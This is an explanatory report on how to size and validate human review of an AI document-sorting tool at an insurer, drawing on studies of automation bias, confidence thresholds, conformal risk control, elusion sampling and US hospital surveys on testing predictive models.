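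The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if this took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If the insurer's staff can approve a folder with one click but have to fill in a form to change it, they may let through errors that they have noticed.

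Wrong answers are harder to reject when they seem well supported. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians with a correct answer kept it against CORA's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the support themselves and the numbers are small, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Some questions may have been confusing enough to make both CORA's answer and its sources look right.

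Showing reviewers the source still helps if checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when it is easier to verify the machine's answer than to solve the task alone. The Roseville police, for example, only had to look at the plate on the car. The insurer's staff can usually open the letter and see what it is about. A passage the tool picked to justify its choice of folder is less useful, because it may omit the sentence that would change the reviewer's mind.

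### Expertise

Experience helped in the mammography experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists gave wrong answers more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than specialists do.

Less experienced people may also gain more from the tool when it is right. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The insurer can't assume that the employees who benefit most from the tool are the best people to check it.

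### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but some over-reliance remains. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA disagreed with it and was wrong. Deciding first also takes more labor, because a clerk who files each document before seeing the tool's answer has already done the work the tool was meant to save.

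Warnings about particular outputs may help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings of each recommendation together, so we can't tell which helped. The traffic light was based on the average judgement of three other language models, so it could show green for a mistake that those models would also make.

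An automatic checker can find many errors but may also raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors, and the best, GPT-5, found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%, which implies that only about four in ten of its flags were right. Newer models may do better.

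The tendency to miss rare errors has proved difficult to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing searchers' responses and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms.

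Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead added extra targets throughout the task and told people after each one whether they had found it. People then missed fewer of the rare targets. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the extra targets. If the insurer planted only misfiled complaints, its staff might get better at spotting those but not misfiled invoices.

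### Correct outputs that reviewers change

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in 67 assessments, correcting an error in 29 and introducing one in 38. Reviewers can also reject a correct output and replace it with a wrong one, a fault known as *algorithm aversion*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

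Because most outputs are correct, even reviewers with a low rate of false objections can object to more correct outputs than wrong ones. Suppose the insurer's staff performed like the experts in *EduPanel*. In 1,000 documents with an error rate of 12.3%, they would object to 44% of the 123 wrong outputs, or 54, and to 10% of the 877 correct ones, or 88. A second look could correct some of the 88 mistaken objections before anyone moved a document, but it would take more staff time.

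Any wrong changes that remain add to the residual error. If staff reviewed all 100,000 documents and wrongly changed 1% of the 87,700 correct ones, they would add 877 errors a year, more than two-fifths of the 2,000 that the insurer will accept.

### Differences between experiments and daily work

Some features of these experiments probably inflate catch rates. In Pakistan, half of the recommendations shown to the doctors in the faulty-advice group were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions shown to Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists. Most companies wouldn't buy a tool that was wrong so often, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Participants also know they are being studied, and Chanda and colleagues' sessions lasted only 20 to 30 minutes. A clerk who checks documents all day may become less careful.

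Other features may make catch rates look too low. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust in a simulated product before the errors began, whereas employees who use a real tool for months can learn where it tends to fail. Employees can also ask a colleague, and they may have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, while a wrong answer about an invented case harms nobody.

Some of these differences raise the catch rate and others lower it, so the insurer can't adjust a published rate to fit its own office. It has to measure the rate among its own reviewers.

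### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The insurer can plant 100 misfiled documents in its reviewers' ordinary queue and count how many they correct. It can tell staff that it sometimes does this, as long as they don't know when or with which documents. It has to keep a list of the planted documents so that it can refile any the reviewers miss.

If the reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. How much review the insurer needs depends heavily on where in that range the true rate falls.

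The planted errors should make up only a small part of the queue. If the tool has misfiled 1,230 of 10,000 documents, planting 100 more errors raises the share of wrong outputs from 12.3% to 13.3%. But if a tool misfiled only 1% of documents and the insurer planted 100 errors among 2,000, the share would rise to about 6%. Reviewers might then become more alert and catch more errors than usual.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students who used an AI assistant to write short programs. Some programs were faulty because the student and the assistant had misunderstood each other, and others because the software had deliberately put a small bug into a correct program. The students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt when the bug was deliberate. These bugs were usually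 confined to one place, while a misunderstanding could affect the whole program. The students already knew that the code had failed a test, so the study measured how well they repaired errors, not how well they noticed them.

A person who invents errors may also choose a mix that differs from the real one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in research papers, warns that the most common or important kinds of real error may be the hardest to catch. Someone planting errors for the insurer might put an invoice among the medical reports, which any clerk would notice, but the tool's real mistakes are more likely to involve documents that could plausibly go in either of two folders.

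Testing reviewers on the tool's own errors is better than planting errors. The insurer's readers have already established the right folders for 400 documents, 49 of which the tool misfiled. The insurer can send all 400 through ordinary review, with the tool's original answers attached, to reviewers who have not seen them before. If they correct 34 of the 49, the catch rate is 69%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 80%. The interval is wider than with 100 planted errors, but the errors are real. The insurer can also use the other 351 documents to measure how often reviewers change a correct answer to a wrong one.

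### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

A company can also estimate how many errors reviewers miss without knowing the right answers in advance. Two reviewers separately check the same outputs, and someone compares the errors they find. Suppose the first finds 80 errors and the second 75, with 60 in common. The second reviewer has found 60 of the first reviewer's 80, or 75%. If the second reviewer finds 75% of all errors, then the 75 errors on the second list are three-quarters of the total, which must be 100:

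estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both = (80 × 75) / 60 = 100

Together the two reviewers found 80 + 75 − 60 = 95 different errors, and they both missed an estimated five more. The estimated total of 100 could be off by about six either way by chance, though the true total can't be lower than the 95 already found. Someone also has to confirm that the items on the two lists are errors, because a false alarm on only one list makes the estimate too high.

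The method assumes that whether one reviewer finds an error doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate of total errors comes out too low. If one reviewer checked folders and the other checked claim numbers, the lists would overlap less and the estimate could be too high.

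Shared blind spots are the most serious problem. Suppose there were 30 more errors that neither reviewer could recognise, because both had learned an outdated filing rule. They would still find 80 and 75 errors, with 60 in common, so the estimated total would still be 100. The true total would be 130, and the first reviewer's catch rate would be 62% instead of 80%.

A third or fourth reviewer with the same training wouldn't catch these errors either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who work on similar tasks with similarly rare targets can make correlated errors, which reduces the benefit of adding reviewers. AI systems can also make correlated errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, so comparing the systems' lists would not have revealed them. The insurer's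 monthly random sample can reveal such errors if the person who files it is outside the review team and works from the current rules.

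## Working out how much to review

The insurer now has estimates of its error rate before review and of its reviewers' catch rate. To find the share of errors that must reach a reviewer, it can rearrange r = e × (1 − s × c):

s = (1 − r/e) / c

The insurer's limit for r is 2%, and we assume that its reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the documents they read. At the vendor's error rate of 4%, s is (1 − 0.02/0.04) / 0.80 = 62.5%. If staff pick documents at random, they have to read that share of the post, or 62,500 documents a year, which takes 3,125 hours at three minutes each.

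On the insurer's own mail, the tool misfiles 12.3% of documents. The same review still removes half of the errors, so 6.15% of documents remain misfiled, three times the limit. The formula gives an s of 105%, so no amount of random review can meet the limit. Reading all 100,000 documents takes 5,000 hours and still leaves 2.46% misfiled. Reviewers who miss a fifth of the errors can meet a 2% limit only if the tool's error rate is 10% or lower.

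Full review would be enough if reviewers caught at least 84% of errors. The test with 100 planted errors gives a range of 71% to 87%, which is too wide to show whether they do. Full review would leave 3.6% of documents wrong at the low end of that range and 1.6% at the high end, before counting any errors that reviewers introduce.

### Reading everything twice

Suppose a second person reads every document without knowing what the first decided, and catches 80% of the errors that the first missed. The error rate falls to 12.3% × 0.20 × 0.20, or about 0.5%, and the two readings take 10,000 hours in total. To get from 2.46% after one reading to 2%, the insurer needs only a second reading of a random 23% of the documents, which adds about 1,170 hours.

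Shared blind spots would raise the 0.5%. If a share b of the errors is invisible to both readers, and each misses a share m of the rest, two readings leave

r = e × [b + (1 − b) × m²]

If an outdated filing rule hides 10% of the tool's errors from both readers, each can still catch 80% of all errors by catching 89% of those they can recognise. Two readings then leave 1.4% of documents wrong, compared with 0.5% if no errors were hidden. If the hidden share is above about 16%, double reading leaves more errors than the 2% limit allows. At 20%, the second reader finds nothing new, because the first has already caught every error that either can recognise.

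Running a tool several times has the same weakness. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had two AI models read fields such as dates and amounts from invoices and order forms, five times each. Consistency across a model's five answers was a poor guide to whether they were right (AUC 0.54 to 0.73), because a model often gave the same wrong value every time. Agreement between the two models was a better guide.

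### Reviewing the least certain outputs

If the tool gives each document a confidence score, staff can review only the documents with the lowest scores. If the least certain half contains 90% of the errors and reviewers catch 95% of those, the remaining error rate is 12.3% × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 1.8%. Staff read 50,000 documents in 2,500 hours, half the time of full review, and leave fewer errors.

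The higher catch rate matters as much as the ranking. With a catch rate of 80%, the same queue would leave an error rate of 3.4%, which is worse than full review. Reviewers may do better with this queue, because 22% of its documents are wrong and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. But a 95% catch rate is higher than those in the experiments, and documents that are hard for the tool may be hard for people too. The insurer has to measure the catch rate on this queue before relying on it.

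The insurer should also plan on an error rate higher than 12.3%. If the rate is 15.8%, the upper end of the interval from its sample, the same review leaves 2.3% of documents in the wrong place. To stay within the limit, the queue would have to contain 92% of the errors, and staff would have to read more than half of the documents. Some of that reading will be unnecessary if the true rate is 12.3%, but planning on 12.3% when the true rate is 15.8% would leave about 290 more documents in the wrong place each year than the limit allows.

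The 90% share is uncertain as well. If 44 of the 49 errors in the sample were in the less certain half, the true share could be anywhere from 78% to 96%. At 78%, the review would leave a 3.2% error rate even if the rate before review were exactly 12.3%.

The insurer may be able to choose documents for review by type, without using confidence scores. Its hard documents and those missing from the vendor's test make up 40% of the post but contain 11,100 of the 12,300 errors (90%). If the insurer could identify these documents automatically, for example by sender or scan quality, staff could read all of them in 2,000 hours.

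### How well confidence scores find errors

Ranking outputs by confidence score helps only if wrong outputs get lower scores than right ones. Scores can be well calibrated without separating the two. If the tool reported 87.7% confidence in every document, it would be perfectly calibrated on the insurer's post, but staff couldn't use the scores to decide which documents to read.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a given passage, and it got 81% right. They then measured how many answers could skip review if 95% of the answers that skipped it had to be right. None could when they selected answers by the model's stated confidence. The stated scores took only eight different values and were close to the average accuracy.

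A scorer trained on the model's internal signals let 62.1% of answers skip review. The other 37.9% contained about 84% of the errors, more than twice their share of the answers. Scorers that used only the text of the questions and answers, which is all that many vendors make available, let 9% to 23% skip. On six sets of questions not used in training, the best scorer let only 20.7% skip, and none of the others let more than 0.4% skip. The researchers work for an AI company. They tested one small model, and a larger model might judge its own answers better.

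Jin and colleagues, who work for the Singaporean bank OCBC, got similar results with documents. When they relied on the models' own confidence, only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields could skip review with an error rate of at most 10%. They raised that share to between 49% and 72% with a score based on signs such as how legible the value was, whether it appeared where it usually does on similar forms, and whether a second model gave the same value. With the error limit lowered to 5%, 28% of fields on real invoices could skip review. The models had read only 52% to 64% of the fields correctly, so a more accurate tool might allow more fields to skip review.

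A tool can also give wrong answers with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an AI model that judges other models' answers, and reports that 21% of the model's errors on one benchmark and 12% on another came with a confidence of 90% or more. If people reviewed only the judgements with confidence below 90%, s, the share of errors that reach a reviewer, would be 79% on the first benchmark and 88% on the second. On a third it would be 55%, although faulty reference answers explain much of that result.

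### Choosing a threshold and testing it

Some confidence thresholds save little work. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies faults on industrial surfaces and sends every output with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. In a test on 270 images, people would have had to review 237 to catch two errors. Both errors were among the 14 outputs that scored below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews.

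That conclusion depends on hindsight, and two errors are far too few to show that 0.60 would work on the next 270 images. A threshold chosen because it did best on a sample tends to do worse on new cases, for the same reason that a vendor's best-scoring version does. Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by setting each threshold on nine-tenths of the answers and testing it on the remaining tenth. Their best scorer met its targets, but one text-only scorer reached 94.2% accuracy with a threshold meant to give 97%, so it let through nearly twice as many errors as intended.

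The insurer can therefore set its threshold using one random sample, then keep it unchanged and count the errors that get past it in another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold keeps errors within the limit without sending staff more documents than they have time to read, the system doesn't qualify to process anything without review. If the insurer changes the threshold after the second sample, it needs a third to test the new one.

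The buyer can also choose a threshold cautiously. Under one rule in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a threshold is acceptable only if the pessimistic end of the estimate meets the target. This has the same purpose as planning on 15.8%.

### Chow's rule and risk-coverage curves

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned costs to wrong readings, rejected characters and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Under what is now called Chow's rule, which he developed further in 1970, a system should answer only if the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of passing the case to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, so the system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

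Suppose a misfiled document takes the insurer's staff 30 minutes to find and correct, and reading a document takes three minutes. If reviewers catch every error, it is worth reading any document with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If they catch only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 3 / (0.80 × 30) = 12.5%, because they will read some misfiled documents without noticing the mistake.

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are right. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that it is not appropriate when a system has estimated its probabilities from data, as systems almost always do. Companies may also struggle to put a cost on a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot deciding when to hand back control. They prefer to set a limit on the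 error rate.

They do this with a *risk-coverage curve*, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Coverage is the share of outputs that skip review, and risk is the error rate among them. The insurer's tool has a risk of 12.3% at full coverage and about 2.5% at 50% coverage. A company can use the curve to find the highest coverage that meets an error limit, or the lowest risk that its reviewers' hours allow.

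The risk differs from the residual error, which is 1.8% across both halves of the insurer's documents. Reviewers leave 554 errors in the 50,000 documents of the less certain half, an error rate of 1.1%, while the unread half has an error rate of 2.5%.

### Guarantees and what they cover

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method uses a labelled sample to choose a confidence threshold. It guarantees, with a probability set in advance, that the error rate among cases above the threshold stays below a limit. It tries a series of thresholds and calculates a pessimistic error rate for each, adjusting for the number of thresholds tried. Using about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold, their system could classify 79% of a standard set of small photographs with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%. The measured rate was 0.92%.

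With 400 documents, the insurer could guarantee much less. About 200 of them would fall in the unread half, and five of those would be wrong. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate among unread documents could be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence, or 2,600 errors a year.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Let R be the average loss in a labelled sample of n cases and B the largest possible loss on a single case. The method picks the least cautious threshold for which

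(n × R + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Suppose the insurer wants at most 1% of all documents to be both wrong and unread. The loss is 1 for such a document and 0 for any other, so B is 1. With n = 400, the number of wrong and unread documents in the sample plus one, divided by 401, must be at most 0.01. The insurer therefore picks the lowest threshold that leaves no more than three of the 49 errors unread.

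The guarantee covers only the unread documents. To keep the total at 2%, reviewers would have to catch about 91% of the errors sent to them. The guarantee also holds only on average, over all the samples the insurer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in images of the gut. They set a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, but results varied by about 1.1 points either way, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

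The loss also must not rise when the insurer makes the threshold stricter. The share of all documents that are both wrong and unread meets this condition, but the error rate among unread documents doesn't, because it can rise if a stricter threshold mostly sends correct documents to review. Jin and colleagues wanted to limit that error rate, so they used a related method, Learn-Then-Test, which tests the candidate thresholds statistically.

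### When the post changes

All these guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same population as the labelled sample. Suppose a broker introduces a new form that soon makes up 5% of the insurer's post, and the tool misfiles half of these forms with high confidence. The documents nobody reads then contain 2,500 more errors, and the residual error rises from 1.8% to about 4.2%. The threshold hasn't changed, and the tool may report the same average confidence as before.

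Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the sample if the change is a known shift in proportions. As with the vendor's figure, reweighting can't account for a type that is missing from the sample. They also calculate a limit on how far the guarantee can fail under any other change, but this limit adds up the difference for every case in the sample. With 400 documents, a difference of 1% for each is enough to make the limit meaningless.

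A system may decline to decide a case because the case could plausibly have more than one answer, which Hendrickx and colleagues call *ambiguity rejection*, or because it is unlike anything in the training data, which they call *novelty rejection*. A low confidence score often reflects ambiguity, but a tool can give a very high score to a form unlike any it was trained on. The insurer can add a separate filter for unfamiliar documents, like the one the Dutch heart-valve researchers used for unusual patients. Jin and colleagues' score partly serves the same purpose, because a form that resembles few earlier ones tends to get a lower score and go to a person.

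### A test of demonstrations and review workloads

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, July 2026) compares what a tool needs to pass a demonstration with what it needs for daily use in a regulated firm. Ahuja tested four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork, such as copying fields from fund documents and checking whether accounts balance. Each model worked in three set-ups: in the first it only did the task, in the second it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, and in the third it then checked its own work. He ran each of the 72 combinations three times.

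A combination passed the demonstration bar if it got everything right on one case in one run. The production bar required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and runs, and identical answers when a run was repeated. It also required that at least 95% of cited passages exist in the source, and that the stated confidence separate right from wrong answers with an AUC of at least 0.70. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 passed the production bar.

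Of the 25 combinations that passed only the demonstration, 22 had accuracy problems, and the other three failed solely because their answers changed between runs. One model got only 32% of answers right when checking whether accounts balanced. It was close to guessing on whether they balanced, and it rarely found the correct size of the discrepancy. One lucky yes-or-no answer in a demonstration could easily have hidden this.

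Ahuja then calculated how much of the output people would have to review to leave at most 1% of it wrong. He set each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Review needed | Review needed, with hindsight | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 |

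The hindsight column uses thresholds chosen with knowledge of the actual errors. It understates the work by a factor of 2.7 for the plain set-up and by about a fifth for the one with citations and confidence. With self-checking, the hindsight figure is the higher one, probably because some thresholds set in advance let too many errors through. Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and did not detectably improve accuracy. Ahuja calls it the only set-up that broke the error limit, but 16 out of 20 is hardly different from 17.

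The 100% review rate for the plain set-up is partly a matter of definition, because Ahuja reasons that without a confidence score, reviewers have no basis for checking less than everything. But they could pick outputs at random. With an average error rate of 3.8% and reviewers who catch every error in the outputs they check, checking about 74% of outputs would leave 1% wrong. Compared with that, citations and confidence scores still reduce the work, but by less than half.

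No reviewers took part, so the study did not measure what share of errors people catch, and the real workload would be higher if they missed some. Ahuja worked alone, and the documents for four of the six tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The production bar reflects his own view of what a firm needs. He also found that one of his answer keys was wrong, so two models had lost marks for correct answers. The percentages are therefore rough, but a buyer can easily copy two of his checks by running the same document three times and looking up the cited passages.

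### Sampling what review skipped

Once the insurer has chosen a threshold, it needs to know how many errors are among the documents nobody reads. Lawyers call this kind of check an *elusion test*. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, and usually uses search terms or software to choose which documents people read. For the test, someone reads a random sample of the rest, and the elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which the court found such a test reasonable and proportional.

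In a patent dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius over a fan worn around the neck, the parties agreed to use an elusion test. According to the law firm Sidley, the sample came from both the documents that no search term had matched and those that reviewers had judged irrelevant. There were 590,706 of these documents, according to the decision on FindLaw. A sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That implies about 490 missed documents, but with only two found in the sample, the true number could be from about 60 to 1,800.

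Whether 490 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found. If it found 500, it missed almost half, and if it found 50,000, it missed about 1%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, warns that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it is, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have reviewed. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* explains that elusion tests are popular anyway because measuring completeness directly takes enormous samples when relevant documents are very rare.

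Checking a sample of 400 unread documents would take the insurer 20 hours. The sample would contain about ten errors, which would mean that the unread half could hold between 680 and 2,270 errors a year. Reviewers also miss 554 errors in the half they read, which this sample doesn't cover, so the insurer should sample those documents too.

Factories have long used a related method, *acceptance sampling*, to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The insurer handles about 8,300 documents a month. After review, someone could refile a sample of 300 from scratch and accept the month's work if no more than two had been misfiled. Otherwise, staff would reread the whole batch, which takes about 415 hours.

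| Share wrong after review | Chance that the month passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 81% |
| 1.0% | 42% |
| 1.8% | 9% |
| 2.0% | 6% |
| 3.0% | under 1% |

This rule rarely passes a month that breaks the 2% limit, but it also fails nine out of ten months in which the residual error rate is 1.8%. A sample of 300 is too small to distinguish 1.8% from 2.3%. The insurer can allow more errors in the sample and pass more months that break the limit, check many more documents, or aim for a residual error rate well below 2%. If it checked 1,000 documents and found ten errors, it could be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 2%.

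### Weighting errors by harm

Under the 2% limit, a misfiled invoice counts the same as a misfiled complaint. Suppose one way of choosing documents for review leaves 1,800 errors, 150 of them in complaints, and another leaves 1,950, 40 of them in complaints. Both meet the limit. If a misfiled complaint does ten times as much harm as any other error, the weighted totals are 3,150 and 2,310, so the insurer should prefer the second method even though it leaves more errors.

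Chow's rule can take this into account. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on AI systems that moderate online content, weighs the cost of each missed error against the reviewer's time multiplied by hourly pay. If a misfiled complaint takes up 300 minutes of the insurer's time instead of 30, the threshold for review falls from 12.5% to 1.25%. Because the tool has filed these complaints as something else, staff would have to read every document that it filed elsewhere but gave more than a 1.25% chance of being a complaint. At such low probabilities, small mistakes in calibration have a large effect on the workload.

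The insurer can also set separate limits, for example 2% for all errors and 0.1% for misfiled complaints. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the insurer can find a threshold for each limit and use the strictest one to meet every limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends their method to limit the average loss in the worst cases, which suits a company that fears a few very expensive mistakes. The extension still assumes new cases resemble the old ones.

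### When review costs more than the tool saves

Ahuja points out that a tool can pay for itself even with full review if checking an output is much quicker than producing it, but not if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Sorting post is close to the second case, because a clerk has to read the letter to check that it is in the right folder.

Suppose clerks take four minutes to file a document by hand and misfile 2% of documents. If the tool misfiles 12.3% and each remaining error takes 30 minutes to correct, the insurer's yearly hours are as follows.

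| Method | Left wrong | Hours of filing or review | Hours putting errors right | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing by hand | 2.0% | 6,667 | 1,000 | 7,667 |
| Tool, random 62.5% reviewed | 6.15% | 3,125 | 3,075 | 6,200 |
| Tool, all reviewed once | 2.46% | 5,000 | 1,230 | 6,230 |
| Tool, all reviewed twice | 0.5% | 10,000 | 246 | 10,246 |
| Tool, least certain half, 95% caught | 1.8% | 2,500 | 892 | 3,392 |
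| Tool, least certain half, 80% caught | 3.4% | 2,500 | 1,722 | 4,222 |

Random review barely changes the total time. Each document takes three minutes to read, and reading it saves an average of 0.123 × 0.80 × 30, or about 2.95 minutes, of later work. In the less certain half, where 22% of documents are wrong, reading a document saves 5.3 minutes on average, even at an 80% catch rate. In the other half, it saves about 0.6 minutes, so the insurer would lose time by reading those documents, though it might still have to read some to meet its limit.

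Reviewing the least certain half is the only method in the table that meets the 2% limit and takes less time than filing by hand, and only if its catch rate is 95%. The hours exclude the vendor's fee and the time the insurer spends on measurements. Two people need about 40 hours to establish the right answers for the first 400 documents, and checking 100 documents a month takes 60 hours a year. The time it takes to file each document by hand matters much more. If it were two minutes instead of four, filing by hand would take 4,333 hours in total, which is less than full review and only about 110 hours more than reviewing the least certain half at an 80% catch rate.

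## Surveys of buyers, and what rules and contracts require

The best evidence on how many buyers test AI products on their own cases comes from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of American hospitals about their computer systems. In 2023 and 2024, the association asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. These models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment.

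### How many hospitals test

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals for the journal *Health Affairs*. According to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias (the base for these two figures is given in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

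*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US health department report, separates hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only some.

| Evaluation on local data | 2023, all or most models | 2023, at least a few | 2024, all or most models | 2024, at least a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
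| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| After the model came into use | not asked | not asked | 58% | 79% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the figures in the first column, so they probably also count hospitals that tested all or most of their models. The share of hospitals that tested any model for accuracy hardly changed between the two years, but those that did test covered more of their models in the second year.

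The figure depends on which hospitals researchers include. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside their electronic record systems. Of this larger group, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and 33% had not done any of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their models.

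In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. A year earlier, the figures were 44% and 66%. The small fall among independent hospitals could be due to chance, because the 2024 sample included only 460 of them, and little more than a third of those used models. Rural hospitals were also less likely to have done this testing than urban ones (60% against 75%), and customers of the market-leading record system were more likely to have done it than customers of other vendors (80% against 52%).

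Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models if they had built their own, which takes much the same expertise. A hospital that buys its models may therefore be less able to test them and more likely to have one designed for different patients. Hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up also reported less testing than those that used them for inpatient risk. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly think administrative tools carry less risk. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the researchers consider possible, including cost, a lack of technical staff, and a belief that nobody requires the tests.

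### What the answers leave out

The survey asks whether a hospital tested its models, but not how it tested them or what it found. A hospital that looked through 20 alerts could give the same answer as Michigan Medicine, which examined 38,455 stays. One person answers for each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and in 2024 about 15% of these respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy.

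The wording also allows a hospital to count a test that used data from elsewhere in its health system. A small hospital in a large system could truthfully report that it had evaluated every model even if none of its own patients were in the test data. This may explain some of the gap between independent hospitals and the rest, and the 71% therefore overstates how many hospitals have validated models on their own patients.

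About half of the hospitals replied in 2024. *From exchange to action*, another study based on the survey, reports that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to reply. Researchers give more weight to replies from under-represented kinds of hospital. But if hospitals that do no testing were less likely to reply than similar hospitals that test, the weights would not correct for that.

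The survey's questions on testing covered predictive models. Since then, hospitals have rapidly adopted generative AI, which writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. Use of generative AI tools built into the record system roughly doubled, from 31.5% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper is about adoption, so it can't show whether testing kept up.

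There is some reason to doubt that it did. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that were using generative AI or planned to within a year. Those that did all three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that did only one. The most careful testers may have been waiting for better evidence. The survey doesn't show how often insurers test their software, though the finding about billing tools suggests that a company might not think to test a document sorter.

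### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires the provider to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

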